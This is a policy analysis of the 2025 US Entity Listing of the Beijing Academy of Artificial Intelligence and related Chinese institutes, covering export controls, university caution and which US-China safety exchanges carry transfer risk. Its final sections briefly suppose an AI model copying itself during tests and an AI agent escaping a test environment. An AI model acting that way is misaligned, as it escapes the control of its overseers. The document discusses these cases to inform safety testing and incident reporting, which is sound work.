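BAAI's listing took effect on 25 March 2025. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so BAAI would need every department's agreement to get off it. The legal standard for listing is fairly low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

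The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, gave its official reason for listing BAAI in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). It accuses BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and says the two developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The notice does not identify a model, chip, purchase or military customer, so outsiders cannot check the finding. Officials may have secret evidence and good reasons to withhold it.

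The notice gives a single reason for listing both organisations, so it is also unclear how much of that reason applies to BAAI. Their listed addresses include neighbouring units on the same floor of a Beijing building, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. BAAI's list of achievements for 2026 covers models, neuroscience, agents and software, so the claim about chips may mainly concern the company, though the claim about models could still apply to BAAI.

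BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and asked the American government to withdraw it, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that BAAI described itself as "non-governmental", a description that fits its legal form better than its funding. BAAI also pointed out that its research is public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng.

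BAAI's openness is a weak defence against claims of military ties. An army can download an open model as easily as anyone else, and an institute that publishes most of its work could still do some for the military. BAAI's flat denial is more relevant, but the institute can hardly disprove evidence it hasn't seen.

BAAI is also on Taiwan's export-control list, according to the OpenSanctions database entry *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. Taiwan may have followed the American decision, so its listing is not independent confirmation.

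### What the listing forbids and what it leaves open

Someone who wants to send something to BAAI has to go through three steps:

1. Find out whether American export rules cover the item. They cover American goods, software and technology, and in BAAI's case some foreign-made products too, which could include a chip made abroad with American tools.
2. If the rules cover it, apply for a licence. This applies even to ordinary items that most Chinese buyers could get without one.
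3. Expect a refusal, because officials review these applications with a "presumption of denial".

The export rules do not cover fundamental research, which is roughly research whose results the scientists are free to publish and intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that a collaboration limited to such research cannot fall under the Entity List's licensing requirements. An American scientist can therefore criticise a BAAI paper at a conference, or write a paper with a BAAI researcher that both intend to publish.

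Joint research usually involves more than conversation. If an American team and a BAAI team designed an open benchmark for deception, they could discuss the design and publish the results without a licence. But the Americans would need a licence to ship BAAI a server, and probably also to email it monitoring software that they meant to keep private. AI Frontiers says that the list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but that the exact boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and it predicts that the listing will have a chilling effect.

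### Why universities are stricter than the law

A university gains little from one professor's contact with BAAI, and a mistake could do it serious harm. Kansas State University warns its employees that criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and $1 million for each violation. Even an unintentional violation could damage the university's reputation and cost it federal research money.

Universities therefore review contacts that may well be legal. *Collaborations with Institutions Active on Federal Restricted Party Lists* (Shaw, 2024) directed Harvard's researchers to new guidance on appointments, internships, visits and joint research, whether or not money was involved. Berkeley Lab, which belongs to the US Energy Department, reviews activities including guest lectures and foreign travel, according to its *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*.

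Northwestern University's *Restricted Party/ Denied Entity FAQs* (2025) gives the most detailed advice. Northwestern does not routinely sponsor visitors employed or funded by a listed body, and it generally tells staff not to let such a body pay for their travel. A visitor with a valid visa may usually join fundamental research on campus. Once the visitor returns to a listed employer, however, Northwestern's staff need a licence to continue the collaboration. This seems stricter than the Commerce Department's own answer, which exempts fundamental research without that condition.

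Co-authorship may also put a researcher's funding at risk. Northwestern reports that the US Army rejected three of its grant proposals, apparently because the researchers had co-written papers with people from restricted organizations. Pentagon policy was that co-authorship alone should not lead to a rejection, and the university appealed. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, has said that co-authorship will not raise a researcher's risk profile. A scientist who depends on Army money therefore has good reason to avoid a BAAI co-author, even when the paper is legal.

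Congress may make this stricter. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would ban the use of federal research awards for collaboration with bodies on many American lists, including the Entity List. "Collaboration" would include writing papers together, except in projects with at least 25 authors or ten institutions. A large international report on AI risk could therefore go ahead, but a federally funded paper on deceptive models by three people would need a waiver if one of them came from BAAI.

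### Cooperation since the listing

The clearest disruption came in March 2026, when NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, published a policy that would have barred papers from any institution under American sanctions, as Baptista reported for Reuters. China's main federation for technology professionals stopped funding members' attendance. The policy went far beyond what the law required, and NeurIPS then reversed it within days, apologising and blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The corrected rule, in its *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and bodies on a much narrower Treasury list, and their affiliates.

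The Wire China expected BAAI's listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI risk. BAAI's absence from the Shanghai scientists' dialogue four months later could be an early example, but that is uncertain. Other contact continued in the summer of 2026, when American scientists spoke at BAAI's conference and members of an American delegation attended CnAISDA's July meeting.

There is no well-documented case of anyone cancelling a safety project because of the listing. This is weak evidence that no projects were lost, because a professor who decides not to invite a BAAI scientist rarely announces it. A better test would be to count BAAI's joint papers with American researchers before and after March 2025 and compare the change with the one at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

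### The record of the other institutes

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added Peng Cheng Laboratory to the Entity List in January 2025. *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) gives the same reason for listing Peng Cheng and six other bodies, most of which work on optics or manufacturing. The Bureau says they acquired or tried to acquire American items to support military modernisation, and had ties to "activities of concern", including hypersonic weapons and software that models weapons damage. The notice doesn't specify which activities were Peng Cheng's. The Bureau is much more precise in another entry, where it accuses a company in Chengdu of supplying the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with precision-guided missiles.

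MERICS provides more detail about Peng Cheng, but this is a think tank's assessment, not an official finding. The PLA is believed to practise offensive operations on the laboratory's cyber range. Fang Binxing, who was behind the range's creation, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, and has called for AI that makes cyberattacks more secretive and effective. MERICS thinks this makes offensive work at the laboratory more plausible. The inference is fair, but Fang's opinions don't show who uses the range. MERICS also connects Gao Wen's research on smart cities with surveillance, because Chinese cities use similar technology to monitor people.

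The most detailed allegations about Zhejiang Lab come from the consultancy Strategy Risks and its sponsor, the campaign group Human Rights Foundation. According to the foundation's announcement, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), the lab works with six PLA institutes. The University of Bath also named the lab as an international partner in a British-funded programme on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. Zhejiang Lab and Carnegie Mellon University worked together on software that follows several people through a crowd. Outsiders could check the joint papers and the Bath programme directly, but the PLA partnerships are harder to assess because the announcement does not name the institutes or describe the work.

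The same announcement contains serious claims about the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, whose director came from a state defence electronics company. Despite the similar name, the institute is a different body from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the claims should not count against the laboratory.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the thinnest public record of military or police ties of the four. Neither it nor Zhejiang Lab is in the two notices that listed BAAI and Peng Cheng, though either could have been listed in another round. The laboratory's first director had founded SenseTime, which the Human Rights Foundation says is under American sanctions over abuses in Xinjiang. This links the laboratory's early leadership to surveillance technology but does not show that the laboratory itself worked for the police. In July 2026 the president of Xidian University spoke at a safety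 forum that the laboratory organised. Xidian and two defence laboratories on its campus are on a Pentagon list of risky research institutions, but the talk was about the limits of AI guardrails.

None of the four institutes is on that Pentagon list, which the University of Pittsburgh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* reproduces. But the July 2026 edition includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of the four universities that had several of China's key safety groups in 2024. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, reports that the Pentagon can no longer fund fundamental research involving any listed institution. The Pentagon also advises "strict caution" about sharing data with these institutions. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of politicising scientific cooperation.

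The list could disrupt safety research more than BAAI's listing did, because university researchers write most of the papers. It could also affect the institutes indirectly. If a Shanghai AI Laboratory scientist also holds a post at Fudan, a partner with Pentagon funding would have to consider the university's status too.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, a founder of Zhejiang Lab, and Baidu, an early backer of BAAI, to its list of firms that it accuses of aiding the Chinese military. Space War's *Beijing says 'firmly opposed' to US blacklist of Chinese companies* reports the Chinese foreign ministry's objection. The listing applies to the two companies, not to the institutes they supported.

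| Institute | Claim | Type of evidence | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Developed models and chips for defence, together with or alongside a company | Official finding; evidence not public | BAAI denies any factual basis |
| Peng Cheng | Sought American items for military modernisation | Official finding, shared with six other bodies | None known |
| Peng Cheng | The PLA practises cyberattacks on its range | Think-tank assessment | None known |
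| Zhejiang Lab | Works with six PLA institutes | Allegation by a consultancy and a campaign group | None known |
| Zhejiang Lab | Partner in a gait-recognition programme | Allegation that programme records could confirm | None known |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | First director founded a company now under sanctions | Documented personal link, not laboratory work | None known |

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of the papers that researchers at the four institutes wrote with military universities. Such a count would be more informative than further allegations. It could start with the National University of Defense Technology and the PLA's engineering universities. It should separate weapons research from work such as medical imaging, and note whether the institute led the work.

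### Whether state ties make the institutes poor partners

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser, sets out much of the case for scepticism about cooperation. He argues that the Communist Party does not allow independent centres of power. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work, and a policy called military-civil fusion aims to give the army access to civilian technology. Remler concedes that practical obstacles slow this down, but argues that no Chinese company can refuse when the party asks. If he is right, a state-backed institute could hardly refuse either, and anything a foreign partner teaches it could reach the army.

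The law is a good reason to assume that an institute cannot keep a secret from the state. But it applies equally to BAAI, Concordia AI and university professors, so it doesn't help distinguish between Chinese partners. Strictly applied, this reasoning would rule out sharing anything sensitive with anyone in China, but it matters little for research that both sides intend to publish.

Remler also thinks that "AI safety" in China is largely an instrument of political control, and that Chinese officials leave the term undefined abroad to hide this. That description fits much official testing but not Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for frontier risk, so a partner can judge a project by what it tests for. A harder problem is that the same methods can serve both safety and political control. Training that makes a model reliably refuse to explain a nerve agent could also make it refuse to discuss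 a banned political subject.

American officials also worry about leaked know-how. The House Select Committee on China found a "pervasive and deeply troubling pattern" of government-funded research with Chinese bodies tied to the defence industry. Its examples, which range from nuclear science to machine learning, show that open scientific cooperation can reach sensitive subjects. But a joint study of nuclear materials is poor evidence about the risks of comparing tests for deception in AI systems.

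Propaganda is a more immediate concern because it does not require secret information. BAAI has already used safety dialogues to defend its reputation, citing its part in them when it objected to the Entity List. Its scientists can still be sincerely worried about AI while the institute benefits from the publicity. Logogram argues that people everywhere, including Chinese scientists, feel anxious when a technology changes the world in ways they cannot control.

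Supporters of cooperation see the state ties as one reason to pursue it. IAPS sought out government-linked bodies when it chose partners for foreign safety institutes, and AI Frontiers calls CnAISDA an authoritative formal channel to China on AI safety. If a British team discovered that a common safeguard failed, an independent scholar in China might have trouble getting a regulator's attention. Zhou Bowen could raise the problem in the standards group he chairs, where several security bodies also have seats. But no one has yet shown that Chinese officials change decisions because of such advice, so claims about the benefits warrant about as much caution as claims about the harms.

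Western safety institutes also have security ties. The US Commerce Department houses the government's AI testing institute and runs the Entity List. Remler reports that Commerce has published three security assessments of Chinese models, and he wants the Energy Department to set up a classified programme to test such models by attacking them. Chinese researchers could reasonably worry about where results they share would end up.

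The comparison is limited because American companies can challenge their government in court and criticise it openly, which Chinese institutes can rarely do. The most important consideration for a foreign partner is whether an institute can publish findings that embarrass Chinese companies or the government. Shanghai AI Laboratory has done this to a modest extent by reporting serious weaknesses in Chinese companies' models. It has not published comparable findings about the government's own use of AI, which would be much harder.

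### Which exchanges carry more risk

Analysts critical of Zhejiang Lab disagree with judging projects by their content. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* quotes them as saying that the risk comes from the laboratory's ties to defence bodies, "not from the scientific framing of the projects themselves". On that view, even a harmless joint paper is a mistake, because it trains the staff and raises the prestige of an institution that also serves the army.

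The argument is fairly strong for long projects that pass on skills, such as a doctoral student's two years in a foreign laboratory, but much weaker for a published test that any PLA engineer could download. Both the partner and the subject therefore matter, and discussing cyberattacks with Peng Cheng Laboratory deserves more caution than discussing honesty tests with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| Exchange | What the other side could gain | Transfer risk |
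|---|---|---|
| Public talks and published papers | Little that it could not read anyway | Low |
| Agreeing on definitions, such as what counts as self-replication | A clearer idea of what foreign testers look for | Low |
| Separate tests of the same open model, comparing only scores | Some insight into the other side's testing skill | Low to moderate |
| Reports of AI incidents | Details of a flaw that someone could still exploit | Moderate, depending on detail and timing |
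| Unpublished ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities | Methods that also work for an attacker | High |
| Unreleased weights, advanced chips or hazardous biology data | The capability itself | Very high |

Testing the same open model separately is probably the best compromise for now. Each team could run a public benchmark on its own machines and send the other only its scores and a description of its method. Neither would have to share private code or an unreleased model. If one team found that the model copied itself in 40 per cent of attempts and the other found 5 per cent, they could work out whether they had used different software or different definitions. Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of Britain's open testing software suggests that common tools can spread without a formal partnership.

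Low-risk exchanges leave out some of what safety researchers most need to learn. A public benchmark may miss a model's most dangerous abilities, and the techniques that reveal them would also interest an attacker. Biological tests pose a similar problem, because a question that measures dangerous knowledge well may contain some of it. Two institutes could still compare the kinds of task they test and how they judge the answers without sharing the questions or the successful attacks.

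Timing matters more for incident reports. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment, a quick warning could help another country's developers check their own systems, but a full description of the flaw could help someone repeat the escape. The sender could share the warning and the type of failure immediately, and hold back the technical details until the affected developers had fixed the flaw.
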